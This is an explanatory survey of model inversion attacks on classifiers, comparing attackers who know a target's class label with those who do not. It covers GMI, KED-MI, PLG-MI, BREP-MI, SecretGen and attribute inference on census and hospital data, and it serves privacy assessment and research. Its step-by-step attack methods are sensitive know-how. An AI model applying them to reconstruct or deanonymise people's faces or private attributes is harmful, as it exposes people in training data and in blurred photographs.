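# Model inversion attacks when the true label is unknown, compared with attacks that know it

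## What model inversion is and where the label enters

A model inversion attack uses access to a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct data from its training set. The usual target is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as photographs by person or X-rays by diagnosis. In the best-known attacks, the attacker starts with a person's name and a face-recognition model and reconstructs a recognisable picture of that person's face. These attacks show that releasing a model can expose people in its training data. Hospitals, companies and researchers often release classifiers, or sell access to them, while keeping the training data private, assuming that the model reveals little about any one person in the data.

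Most published model inversion attacks start from the label, the class that the attacker wants to reconstruct. For a face classifier, the label is a person's name. A real attacker may instead have something like an old photograph with the face blacked out and no indication of who is in it. How much a classifier leaks to that attacker is a separate question, and answering it requires a few distinctions that the literature does not always make.

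### What the classifier returns and what the attacker sees

A face classifier with 1,000 identities returns 1,000 confidences for each photograph, one per person. Each confidence is between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1. In a neural network they usually come from a final softmax function, which turns the raw score $s_i$ of each class into $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. For a photograph of person 417, the classifier might return 0.93 for class 417, 0.02 for class 88 and tiny amounts for everybody else. The predicted class is the one with the highest confidence. The true label is the class to which the photograph really belongs, which is 417 here even if the classifier predicts another class.

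The private data are the photographs the developer used to train this classifier, the target model. The attacker has none of them but can usually gather similar pictures, the public data, for instance by crawling the web for faces. *SecretGen* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used 25,000 photographs of 1,000 people from CelebA, a large collection of face images, as private data and 50,000 photographs of 2,000 other people as public data. Researchers keep the two groups of people separate so that the public data show the attacker only what faces look like in general. Anything the attack gets right about person 417 in particular must then come from the target model or from another clue the attacker holds.

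Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can reach. Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access the attacker has all the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the confidence in class 417 would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter.
- With black-box access the attacker can only submit images and read off the confidences.
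- With label-only access the attacker submits images and gets back the predicted class, "417", and no number with it.

Kahla and colleagues regard label-only access as the most realistic level, since a service open to the public doesn't need to expose its raw scores. Some researchers count it as a strict form of black-box access, so it helps to check whether a "black-box" attack uses scores or only labels.

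### From drug doses to faces

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion with an attack on a regression model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug against blood clots, from age, height, medical background and two genetic markers. The attacker knows the patient's background and final stable dose, and tries to infer one of the markers. The attack tries each possible value of the marker, runs the completed profile through the model, and favours values whose predicted dose is close to the real one, weighted by how common they are. It beat guessing from population frequencies by up to 22 percentage points, and did only about 5 points worse than a model trained directly to predict the marker. The known dose is the label, so the original attack was label-informed.

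An attacker can try every value of a marker with three variants, but not every possible photograph with about 10,000 pixels. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart instead started from a blank image and used the gradient to change the pixels step by step, raising the model's confidence in the chosen name. They attacked classifiers that distinguished 40 people, then asked crowd workers to pick the victim out of five photographs or answer that the victim was not there. When the victim's photograph was included, workers identified the victim up to 87% of the time for the simplest classifier. Reconstructions from networks with hidden layers were fainter or blurrier.

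The attack's running time depended heavily on access to the model. With direct access to the gradients, one reconstruction took 1.4 seconds for the simplest classifier and about 21 minutes for a network with one hidden layer. Estimating the same gradients from black-box queries would have taken 50 to 80 days per face for the larger networks.

The 2015 paper also describes an attacker who has a photograph of a blurred face and wants to identify the person. The blur is too heavy for the classifier to recognise the person, so the attacker has no label to target. The experiments on this attack are in a companion report rather than the conference paper, and most later attacks assume that the attacker knows the target's name.

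### Searching among realistic images

Pixel-by-pixel search works poorly on deep networks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Model Inversion Attacks* that it tends to produce images that score very highly for the target class but show nothing meaningful. Almost none of the vast number of possible pixel combinations are faces. A classifier trained only on faces still has to spread its confidence over the 1,000 identities when the input is coloured noise, and some noise happens to score 0.99 for person 417.

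The remedy is to search only among images that look like faces. For this the attacker uses a generator, a neural network that turns a list of random numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The attacker can train the generator on public faces alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. If training succeeds, most latent vectors produce a plausible face, and a small change in the vector produces a slightly different face. The attacker then adjusts the latent vector instead of the pixels. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) brought this method to deep classifiers, and attacks in the 2026 literature still use it.

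Up to the choice of terms and weights, such an attack looks for the latent vector

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \left[-\log F_c(G(z)) + \lambda R(z)\right]$$

where $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from $z$, $F_c$ is the target model's confidence in class $c$, and $R$ is a penalty on unrealistic images, with weight $\lambda$. The first term falls as the model grows more confident that the picture shows person $c$.

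The label enters as the subscript $c$ and guides the whole search. Without the first term, the search could end at any realistic face. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the stages of PPA, a 2022 attack that uses a ready-made generator. The attacker samples many random latent vectors, keeps those with the highest confidence in the target class, and optimises them towards that class. The attacker then keeps the images whose confidence in that class stays high under random distortions. With the wrong $c$, every stage would still run, but the result could be a realistic image of the wrong person.

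### A picture of a class or a picture of a record

"Reconstructing the training data" can mean class-level recovery or record-level reconstruction. In class-level recovery, the attacker picks a class and tries to produce a representative image of it, such as a face that passes for person 417, though it may match none of the photographs of 417 in the private data. In record-level reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover one particular photograph.

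Authors use different terms for the two goals. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, call them "training class inference" and "data reconstruction". Liu and Zhu (2026), in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, use "recovery" for the class and "reconstruction" for the specific input. Many papers use "reconstruction" for both.

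Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *SoK* that other researchers have complained that model inversion yields only one representative per class and so falls short of reconstructing real data. How much this matters when judging what a model leaks depends on what a class is. In a face classifier, each class is a person, so a good representative already exposes someone. Zhang and colleagues also attacked a classifier that sorts chest X-rays by disease. Each class there contains many patients, and a typical image of a diseased lung need not expose any of them.

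In class-level recovery, the attacker always knows the label because they choose it. They can run the search for each of the 1,000 classes in turn. The label can be unknown only in record-level recovery, where the attacker starts from some trace of the photograph and may not know whose it is.

That trace may be a blurred copy or a masked record, which is a copy with the sensitive part removed. People publish such pictures because they think the blur or mask protects whoever is in them. The trace may also be the model's own output. Yang and colleagues give the example of users who post the scores from a face-rating service on social media. The attacker in their paper trains a second network to run the classifier backwards, from confidences to image, and doesn't need the true label. The input behind those scores need not come from the training set, so a successful reconstruction may expose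 the model's users rather than the people in its private data.

When an attacker has a masked record, the visible part, such as hair and shoulders, narrows down what the full picture can look like, and a generator can fill the hole with a convincing face. Zhang and colleagues distinguish inpainting, which fills gaps plausibly, from inversion, which has to produce the face of one specific person. In the formula above, that requires a value for $c$. Yuan and colleagues tested whether an attacker can guess that value and still succeed.

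### Label-only does not mean label-uninformed

In a label-only attack, the model returns a predicted class without confidences. The term can be misread as meaning that the attacker lacks the target's true label, which is a separate matter. An attack is label-uninformed if the attacker does not know the target record's true label, whatever the model returns.

The attack by Kahla and colleagues needs the target label, even though the model returns only a predicted class. The algorithm takes the target class as an input, for example person 417. The attacker generates faces until the model assigns one to 417, then tests points on a small sphere around that face's latent vector and moves away from those the model assigns to somebody else. Once the model assigns every tested point to 417, the attacker enlarges the sphere and repeats, working towards the middle of the class. At each query the attacker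 uses only whether the answer was 417, so without the label the attack would have no direction to follow.

| | Attacker knows the true label | Attacker does not know the true label |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker sees confidences or parameters** | Zhang and colleagues: find a realistic face that the model assigns to a chosen person | Yuan and colleagues: complete a masked photograph of an unidentified person; Yang and colleagues: rebuild an input from its confidences |
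| **Attacker sees only the predicted class** | Kahla and colleagues: find a representative face for a chosen person | Ye and colleagues (below): take the predicted class of an unseen record and build a representative of that class |

*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) is the second method in the lower left cell. It trains an image generator on public data tagged with the target model's predicted labels. The attacker then gives the generator random noise and the label of the class they want to recover.

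The lower right cell is the hardest to fill. *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who never sees the record, only the class that the model predicted for it. Its subtitle, "The Attack that Requires the Least Information", describes the model's output fairly but fits the rest of the set-up less well, because the attacker also collects other records of the same class. For faces, these are other pictures of the same person, such as the internet profile shots in the paper's motivating example. The attacker is then using the predicted class in place of the true label, and Ye and colleagues say that such an attacker can only reconstruct a meaningful representative of each class.

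A label chosen from 1,000 possible classes carries at most about ten bits of information. Two photographs of person 417 that the model classifies correctly get the same label, so an attacker cannot use it to tell them apart. Liu and Zhu therefore give the attacker confidences or internal features when they test the reconstruction of specific inputs, and note that a label-only interface supplies neither. A masked record partly avoids this problem, because the hair, the shoulders and the wall come from the photograph itself, regardless of how little the model returns.

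## Deciding whether the attacker can be assumed to know the label

Anyone testing a classifier for leaks has to decide what the simulated attacker knows, and can easily supply the true label without noticing. The tester has the private data, so they know that a masked photograph shows person 417 and can enter 417 as the target. Whether a real attacker could do the same depends on where the photograph came from and what the model's classes represent.

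Assuming the attacker knows the label can change which model looks safer. Yuan and colleagues attacked four face classifiers with white-box access. The classifier that leaked most when they supplied the label ranked third for leakage when they withheld it.

### When it is reasonable to assume the label

In class-level recovery, the attacker knows the label because they pick the class. When the target is a particular record, the attacker may know the label from an ordinary source, such as a photograph's caption or, if a company trained a door-entry system on its staff, the staff names on its website. Fredrikson and colleagues found that face-recognition services commonly return the person's name along with the confidence, so anyone who queries such a service can start compiling a list of its classes. Numbered classes are only a small obstacle to an attacker with one clear picture of the person,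 who can submit it and read off the predicted class.

Assuming that the attacker knows the label is also the more cautious choice. An attacker who knows the label can always ignore it, so the best possible attack with the label is at least as good as the best possible attack without it. A developer who wants an upper limit on the leak before releasing a model should therefore assume the attacker has the label. In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) follow a similar rule for attacks on tables of personal data, assuming a weaker attacker when they demonstrate an attack and a stronger one when they test a defence.

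In practice, the upper limit is only an estimate, because a tester runs particular published attacks rather than the best possible one. If a label-informed attack fails, a better one may still succeed.

### When the attacker has a picture and no name

People usually blur or mask a face to hide whose it is. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Gaussian Blurred Face Images for Deanonymization Attacks*, list news photographs of crime victims, pictures of protesters, and social media posts that show strangers drinking or stealing. Zhang and colleagues point out that publishers of public datasets blur or mask faces for the same reason, and they propose these pictures as auxiliary information for the attacker. Their attack still takes the identity as an input. That is reasonable for a captioned photograph, but not for a face in a crowd, where the blur was supposed to hide the identity.

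An attacker can sometimes recover the victim's name without touching the target model. Zhai and colleagues built a system that sharpens a heavily blurred face and then searches for a match among 28,000 reference photographs. When the reference set contained other pictures of the same person, the system found the right identity 95.9% of the time. The label-informed test is the right one for such an attacker. But this attacker already has clear photographs of the victim, so they would learn little from a typical picture of the victim's face recovered from the classifier. The result also depends on the blur leaving traces of the face, whereas a black rectangle leaves only the hair, the clothes and the background.

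The attacker may also not know what the classes mean. A stolen model file may have 1,000 outputs numbered from 0 to 999, with no list of names. Gu and Chen (2023), in *GAN-Based Domain Inference Attack*, consider an attacker who knows only the image size and the number of classes, and can't tell whether the model sorts faces, digits or clothes. They argue that assuming the attacker knows the model's purpose is fair for a public service, but less so for a private model that somebody has broken into. The attacker uses this knowledge to choose public data, and in their experiments the lack of suitable data lowered attack accuracy by up to about 30%.

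To find a suitable kind of public data, Gu and Chen train an image generator on each of several candidate datasets, continue the training with feedback from the target model, and measure how far each generator's output drifts. The dataset whose generator drifts least is probably closest to the private data. This method doesn't identify the class of any particular record.

An attacker can know a record's label without knowing whom it identifies. If they know that a record belongs to class 417 but not who that is, they can run the search as usual, and the resulting face may reveal the person's identity. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) mentions this as one of the uses of class-level recovery. Here, "label-uninformed" describes only an attacker who doesn't know the class. For example, they may have a masked photograph but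 not know which class it belongs to, so the search has no target.

### Trying every class

An attacker who doesn't know the label could try all 1,000. Zhang and colleagues run their search from five random starting points for 1,500 steps each, which makes 7,500 steps per label and 7.5 million for the whole list. That is a lot of computing for one photograph, but a determined attacker could do it.

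For each class, the search fills in the masked photograph with a face that the model assigns to that class. The attacker is left with 1,000 pictures that share the same hair, shoulders and wall but show up to 1,000 different people, at most one of whom is the right person.

The attacker also cannot simply keep the picture with the highest confidence. The search has pushed every picture towards high confidence in its own class, so the final scores mostly show how well each search went. A class may score well because its faces are easy to generate. To choose properly, the attacker has to work out which person is likely to be behind the mask, which again means inferring the label.

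*Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017) warns of a related danger in older model inversion attacks, which use no generator. The image they produce for a class may be only a prototype that barely resembles the real data, and the attacker might mistake it for secret information. With a realistic generator, a wrong completion is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary photograph.

Trying every class makes sense if the attacker wants a picture of everyone in the private data. It can also help an attacker who has outside information. For example, an attacker who knows the photograph comes from a wedding with 12 guests in the training set can check all 12 faces by hand.

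### What the label is worth in terms of probability

Write $x_{ns}$ for the visible (non-sensitive) part of the photograph, $x_s$ for the hidden (sensitive) part and $y$ for the label. Zhang and colleagues describe the best that a label-informed attacker can do with a model $f$ as

$$p_f(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \propto p_f(y \mid x_s, x_{ns})\; p(x_s \mid x_{ns})$$

The last factor is the inpainting term. It gives the probability of each possible face given only the visible part, and the attacker can estimate it from public data. The factor before it is the model's confidence in class $y$ for the completed picture. The attack therefore favours faces that are likely given the visible part and that the model classifies as person $y$ with high confidence. Without the label, the attacker doesn't know which of the 1,000 confidences to use.

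Suppose the attacker tries every class and weights each result by the probability of that class. By the law of total probability,

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x_{ns})\; p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) = p(x_s \mid x_{ns})$$

The right-hand side is plain inpainting. Completing the photograph separately for each person therefore gives the same result as inpainting if the attacker knows no more about who is in it than the inpainting already took into account. To do better, the attacker needs a better estimate of $p(y \mid x_{ns})$, the probability of each person given only the visible part. The target model can supply one if its training has linked people to their hair, clothes or backgrounds more closely than public data would.

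A small example shows how good the estimate has to be. Suppose only persons 417 and 88 could be in the photograph, each with probability 0.5, and the attacker wants to know whether the hidden face has a beard. In pictures like this one, 417 has a beard 90% of the time and 88 has one 20% of the time. An attacker who can't tell the two apart puts the probability of a beard at

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

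and does best by always guessing "beard".

Now suppose the attacker can use the model to match the visible part to the right person 90% of the time, perhaps because 417's training photographs mostly show a brick wall and 88's a garden. If the match is 417, the probability of a beard rises to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$. If the match is 88, the probability falls to $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$, and the attacker should guess "no beard", which is right 73% of the time. The two cases are equally common, so on average the attacker is right 78% of the time.

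| What the attacker has | Correct guesses about the beard |
|---|---|
| One completion per person, chosen by coin toss | 50% |
| The visible part and public data (inpainting) | 55% |
| A clue from the model that is right 60% of the time | 57% |
| A clue from the model that is right 90% of the time | 78% |
| The true label | 85% |

Choosing the label by coin toss does worse than inpainting because the attacker picks the wrong person half the time. Weak clues barely help. A clue that was right 55% of the time would leave the score at 55%, since the attacker would guess "beard" whatever the clue indicated.

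If public photographs already link 417 to the brick wall, the attacker can reach 78% without the target model, so the model isn't responsible for the leak even though the attack succeeds. The relevant figure is therefore how much the model improves on what public data allow. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks*, by Busa-Fekete, Dick and colleagues, defines a similar measure for a different setting, in which somebody publishes a protected version of a dataset's labels, such as totals over groups. Its "reconstruction advantage" is the increase in an attacker's ability to infer an example's true label after the protected labels are published. The equivalent for a classifier is how much more often the attacker picks the right class for a masked record with the model than without it.

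However, a model that gives no clue about who is in this photograph may still reveal what the 1,000 people it was trained on look like, which an inpainting model trained on strangers can't do. The attacker could then pick one of the 1,000 at random and be right about once in 1,000 tries. This improves on inpainting, but too little to matter for a single record unless the list of candidates is short.

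Yuan and colleagues expect the model to have learned some link between background and identity. They expect a stronger link if the model has overfitted (fitted its training photographs too closely). Their attack uses this link to choose a pseudo-label, which risks steering the picture towards the wrong person.

### The same assumption in attribute inference

The question also comes up in attribute inference, where the record is a row in a table of personal data. The attacker knows most of the row and tries to infer one hidden entry, such as marital status. The label is what the target model predicts, for example whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) describe the usual approach. The attacker tries every possible value of the missing entry and uses the known label to choose between them, as in the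 warfarin attack.

Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues (2022), in *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?*, propose two such attacks, and both need the true label. The first, CSMIA, uses confidences. To find out whether somebody is married, the attacker submits the row twice, once with "married" and once with "single", and compares the two predicted incomes with the true one:

- If only one version gives the correct income, the attacker picks that version.
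- If both are correct, the attacker picks the one with the higher confidence.
- If both are wrong, the attacker picks the one with the lower confidence.

The reasoning is that the model is more likely to predict income correctly for the real row because it was trained on that row. Without the true income, the attacker would see two predictions but could not tell which of the three cases applied.

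The second attack, LOMIA, needs no confidence scores, and Mehnaz and colleagues call it "label-only", but it requires more true labels than the first. The attacker collects the training records for which exactly one value of the hidden entry makes the target model predict the true label, then trains a second model on them, treating that value as correct. This requires the true label of every training record the attacker checks. The attacker also needs the label of each new target, because the second model takes it as an input. When the target model was a decision tree trained on census data, 9,263 of the 35,222 training records qualified, and the value was right for 7,254 of them.

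In that experiment the attack relied almost entirely on the label, income. Income accounted for 90.4% of the importance of all inputs to the second model, and the attack performed about as well without the nine other known attributes. LOMIA guessed "married" for 8,709 of the 8,773 high earners and for only 62 of the 26,449 others. It had more or less learned the rule that high earners are married, which is useless to an attacker who doesn't know the income.

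Whether it is realistic to assume the attacker knows the label depends on the dataset. One target model predicts income bracket, which an attacker might well guess for a neighbour. Another predicts how happy people are in their marriages, and the attacker wants to infer whether they watched an X-rated film in the past year. It is hard to imagine an attacker who knows how happy someone's marriage is but needs a classifier to find out whether they watched such a film.

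Jayaraman and Evans also tested how much access to the model adds to what an attacker could infer from similar data alone. Filling in a missing entry from such data is called imputation, the counterpart of inpainting for images. In one test on Texas hospital records, each attacker had to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records to learn from, imputation was right for 62% of them, the best black-box attack for 60% and the white-box attack for 64%, so the model made hardly any difference. With only 50 similar records, imputation was right for 24%, the best black-box attack for 33% and the white-box attack for 50%.

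Kabir and colleagues add that imputation also depends on how closely the attacker's own records resemble the private ones. They trained target models on census and hospital data, varying how strongly the hidden entry correlated with the label. As the correlation grew stronger, CSMIA and LOMIA improved over most of the range, while imputation fell behind because its own data lacked the same strong correlation. In both studies, access to the model helped most when the attacker's public data were scarce or unlike the private data. By the same reasoning, an assessor with ample, closely matched public data should expect a label-uninformed attack on images to gain less over inpainting.

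### What each family of attacks requires

Common ways of classifying these attacks don't consider whether the attacker knows the label. *MIBench* (2024), a benchmark for model inversion, divides attacks by access to the target model, and Wen and colleagues divide them by type of training, access to the model and access to data. Zhou and colleagues, however, list a target identity or class among the kinds of prior knowledge that early studies relied on, and treat an attack with no prior knowledge as a limiting case.

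In the table below, "observed output" means something the model computed from the private record and the attacker saw, as opposed to answers to the attacker's own queries. An inversion network, which turns such an output back into an image, can work without the label because the output was computed from the private record. Gradient matching, an attack on systems that share training updates, can work without the label for the same reason. Wen and colleagues describe an attacker who starts with a made-up image and label and adjusts both until they produce the same gradients as the private record.

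| Attack family | True label | Masked record | Observed output | White-box access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level search with gradients (Zhang and colleagues) | Attacker chooses the class | No | No | Yes |
| Class-level search with predicted classes only (Kahla and colleagues) | Attacker chooses the class | No | No | No |
| Label-informed completion (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
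| Label-uninformed completion (Yuan and colleagues) | No, uses a pseudo-label | Yes | No | No, but it helps |
| Inpainting baseline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inversion network (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | Yes, the confidences | No |
| Representative of an observed class (Ye and colleagues) | No, uses the predicted class | No | Yes, the predicted class | No |
| Gradient matching | No | No | Yes, the gradients | Yes |
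| Attribute inference with confidences (CSMIA) | Yes, for each target | Yes, the rest of the row | No | No |
| Attribute inference with predicted classes only (LOMIA) | Yes, for the whole training set | Yes, the rest of every row | No | No |

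## Running the label-informed attack as a reference

To measure what an attacker loses by not knowing the label, an assessor first needs a score for an attacker who knows it. If this reference attack is weak, the label will look less valuable than it is. Most label-informed attacks keep the structure of Zhang and colleagues' generative model inversion attack (GMI) and change one or two parts.

### How GMI works

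GMI has two stages. In the first, the attacker trains a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ on public faces. The discriminator gives each image a realism score, and the two networks compete over

$$\min_G \max_D \; E_x[D(x)] - E_z[D(G(z))]$$

Here $x$ is a public photograph and $z$ is a random latent vector.

A generator trained only in this way might produce realistic faces that the target model can hardly tell apart, which would leave the attacker with nothing to search for. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a diversity loss:

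$$\max_G \; E_{z_1, z_2}\left[\frac{\|\phi(G(z_1)) - \phi(G(z_2))\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}\right]$$

The function $\phi$ gives the target model's features for an image, the numbers that its last layer turns into class scores. The term rewards the generator for turning different latent vectors into images with different features. Computing it requires white-box access but no labels for the public photographs.

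In the second stage the attacker stops training the generator and searches for the latent vector

$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \left[-D(G(z)) - \lambda_i \log F_c(G(z))\right]$$

The first term is the realism loss, which falls as the discriminator's score rises. The second is the identity loss, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_i$ of 100. The identity loss is the negative logarithm of the target model's confidence in the known class $c$. If the confidence in person 417 rises from 0.01 to 0.93, the identity loss before weighting falls from 4.6 to 0.07. The attacker repeats the search from five starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

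GMI therefore uses the label twice, both times through $F_c$. The label directs the search and determines which of the five results the attacker keeps. An attacker who doesn't know the label can still complete the first stage, but has no identity loss to guide the second.

GMI can also start from a masked or blurred image. For a masked image, the generator takes the image and the outline of the mask as extra inputs. A second discriminator checks small patches along the mask's edge so that the generated face blends smoothly into the original image. For a blurred image, the generator takes only that image as an extra input, and one discriminator is enough. The identity loss is the same in both cases, so the attacker still has to supply $c$.

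### Why better classifiers leak more to this attacker

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about which models are vulnerable. As before, $x_s$ is the hidden part of the photograph, $x_{ns}$ the visible part and $y$ the label. They define the predictive power of the hidden part under a model $f$ as

$$U_f(x_{ns}, y) = E_{x_s \sim p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})}\left[\log p_f(y \mid x_s, x_{ns}) - \log p_f(y \mid x_{ns})\right]$$

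This is the gain in the model's log-confidence in the right person when the hidden face is added to the visible part, averaged over the faces that person $y$ could plausibly have in this picture.

The theorem says that if two models $f_1$ and $f_2$ satisfy $U_{f_1}(x_{ns}, y) \geq U_{f_2}(x_{ns}, y)$ for every label $y$, then the best label-informed attack on $f_1$ comes at least as close to the true distribution as the best one on $f_2$. The true distribution, $p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})$, is that of the hidden face given the person and the visible part. The attack produces a model-based estimate of it, $p_f(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})$. Zhang and colleagues measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.

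The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, the attack's result is

$$p_f(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) = \frac{p_f(y \mid x_s, x_{ns})\; p(x_s \mid x_{ns})}{p_f(y \mid x_{ns})}$$

Putting this into the definition of the KL divergence and rearranging gives

$$D_{KL}\big(p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \,\|\, p_f(x_s \mid y, x_{ns})\big) = D_{KL}\big(p(x_s \mid y, x_{ns}) \,\|\, p(x_s \mid x_{ns})\big) - U_f(x_{ns}, y)$$

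The first term on the right is the error of plain inpainting, which is the same for every target model. So $U_f$ is exactly how much the model improves on inpainting, assuming the attacker can estimate the inpainting term well from public data.

These results assume a known $y$, so the theorem can mislead anyone who applies it to an attacker without the label. Suppose two classifiers both give person 417 a confidence of 0.9 on the full photograph. From the visible part alone, the first gives 417 a confidence of 0.001, while the second gives 0.3 because it has learned to associate 417 with the brick wall. The hidden face then adds about $\log 900 = 6.8$ to the log-confidence for the first classifier and $\log 3 = 1.1$ for the second. By the theorem's measure, the first is far more vulnerable, even though the second is the one that helps an attacker work out who is behind the mask.

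Experiments broadly support the theorem for an attacker who knows the label. When Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training photographs per person and two standard training techniques, attack accuracy generally rose with the predictive power of the hidden part. In *MIBench*, most newer attacks also did better against more accurate classifiers. An assessor should therefore expect the label-informed score to rise when a developer improves the model, even if nobody has mishandled the data.

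### What GMI recovered in the original experiments

Zhang and colleagues attacked three face classifiers, each trained on 30,000 CelebA photographs of 1,000 people. The images were 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives attack accuracy for the strongest classifier, face.evoLVe. The last column is GMI's score minus the inpainting score. The centre mask covers the middle of the face, and the T-shaped mask is designed to hide all the identifying features.

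| What the attacker has besides the label | Pixel-by-pixel search | Inpainting baseline | GMI | Gain over inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 46% | 46 points |
| A blurred copy | 1% | 6% | 51% | 45 points |
| A copy with the centre masked | 12% | 34% | 82% | 48 points |
| A copy with a T-shaped mask | 11% | 20% | 64% | 44 points |

The attack reached 82% with the centre mask, but inpainting reached 34% without using the target model. Zhang and colleagues note that the centre mask can leave the mouth visible. The model and the label together add 44 to 48 points over inpainting in every row. For VGG16, the weakest classifier, the gain varied more, from 28 points with no copy of the photograph to 44 with the centre mask.

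GMI also recovered general traits. With the T-shaped mask, a separate classifier correctly identified whether the person wore glasses in 95% of GMI's completions and 82% of the inpainted ones. The figures for whether the person was young were 94% and 73%.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend on the scoring. In *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, Chen, Kahla and colleagues reran GMI without a copy of the photograph, and it scored 31% on face.evoLVe instead of 46%. Part of the difference may be due to scoring, since they averaged over five reconstructions per person, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept the one with the lowest identity loss. An assessor should score every attack in a comparison the same way.

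### What later attacks changed

GMI's generator learns what faces look like in general, with little guidance about the private classes. Chen and colleagues showed how this can go wrong, using a target model that classified handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and public data that contained only 5 to 9. When targeting 0, GMI tended to generate a 6. The target model had no class for 6 and confidently classified the image as a 0, so the search counted as a success. An evaluation model that could recognize all ten digits put GMI's attack accuracy at 8%.

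KED-MI, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021, reached 68% on the same task. The attacker runs the public images through the target model and trains the discriminator to predict the resulting confidences as well as to spot fakes. This pushes the generator to keep the features that matter for the private classes. In the second stage, the attacker looks for a distribution of latent vectors for the chosen class, described by a mean and a spread, instead of a single vector. Images generated from this distribution show the same person with different poses and expressions.

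On face.evoLVe, KED-MI scored 81% against GMI's 31%. On VGG16, the new discriminator alone raised accuracy from 21% to 35%, the distribution alone raised it to 47%, and the full method reached 72%. Chen and colleagues also attacked three classifiers at once, all trained on the same private data, and reached 95%, so a developer who releases several models built from one dataset should test them as a group.

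*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents PLG-MI, an attack whose generator takes the class as an input. To build the training set, the attacker runs all the public photographs through the target model and, for each private class, picks those with the highest confidence in that class. If person 417 is a young man with blond hair, most of the strangers picked for class 417 will look similar to him. The attacker tags these pictures "417", trains the generator on the tagged pictures from all classes, and then searches only among the faces the generator produces for tag 417.

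Yuan, Chen and colleagues call these tags pseudo-labels, but SecretGen uses that term for the attacker's guess at who is in a private photograph. PLG-MI involves no such guess, because its tags go on public pictures of strangers and the attacker specifies the target class as usual.

PLG-MI also replaces the identity loss. With GMI's logarithm, the gradient with respect to the raw score of class $c$ is $F_c - 1$, so at a confidence of 0.99 it has shrunk to $-0.01$ and the search slows almost to a halt. PLG-MI minimises

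$$-s_c + \max_{j \neq c} s_j$$

instead, where $s_j$ is the raw score of class $j$. This rewards the attacker for widening the lead of class $c$ over its closest rival, however confident the model already is.

On three CelebA classifiers, PLG-MI scored between 97% and 100%, compared with 63% to 74% for KED-MI. Its score also fell less when the public data was unsuitable. With public faces from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr photographs, PLG-MI still scored 89% on VGG16, while KED-MI fell to 34% and GMI to 11%.

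Plug and Play Attacks (PPA) use StyleGAN, a large ready-made generator of detailed faces, so they don't need to train a generator for each target model. PPA uses the label in all three stages: selecting the initial latent vectors, optimising them with a loss based on the model's normalised raw scores, and selecting the final images. On an undefended model, *Confidently Wrong* tracked the distance from each image to the nearest private photograph of the target person. This distance shrank steadily as the confidence rose, so following the label's score did lead towards the right face.

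Two attacks from 2024 build on such generators. PPDG-MI follows PPA's procedure but also fine-tunes the generator on "pseudo-private" data, which are the attack's own reconstructions that already resemble the private class. IF-GMI adjusts the outputs of the generator's intermediate layers as well as the latent vector, which gives it finer control over the image than adjusting the latent vector alone.

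### Label-only attacks also receive the target class

BREP-MI, the boundary-repulsion attack of Kahla and colleagues, scored 75.67% on a CelebA classifier when the attacker specified which people to reconstruct. White-box KED-MI scored 82% on the same people, and GMI scored 32%.

Kahla and colleagues also describe an "untargeted" version, in which the attacker accepts any $n$ classes instead of a fixed list. This is easier because the attacker can skip classes that are hard to invert. It doesn't help an attacker who has a masked photograph of an unknown person, because that attacker needs one particular class.

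*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) introduces LOKT, which trains substitute models to imitate the target model's decisions, then runs a white-box attack on the substitutes instead of searching the target model directly. A generator produces faces for each class, the target model labels them, and the substitutes learn those labels. Nguyen and colleagues take the target identity as given in their problem statement. With three substitutes, LOKT reached 93.93% on a CelebA classifier with about 12.7 million queries, compared with 73.93% and 18 million queries for BREP-MI.

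The generated faces matter because public photographs cover the private classes unevenly. Some private people resemble few of the strangers in the public data, so the target model assigns hardly any photographs to them. In a simpler test with one substitute and KED-MI as the white-box attack, attack accuracy was 5.87% when the substitute was trained on labelled public photographs and 42.07% when it was trained on generated faces.

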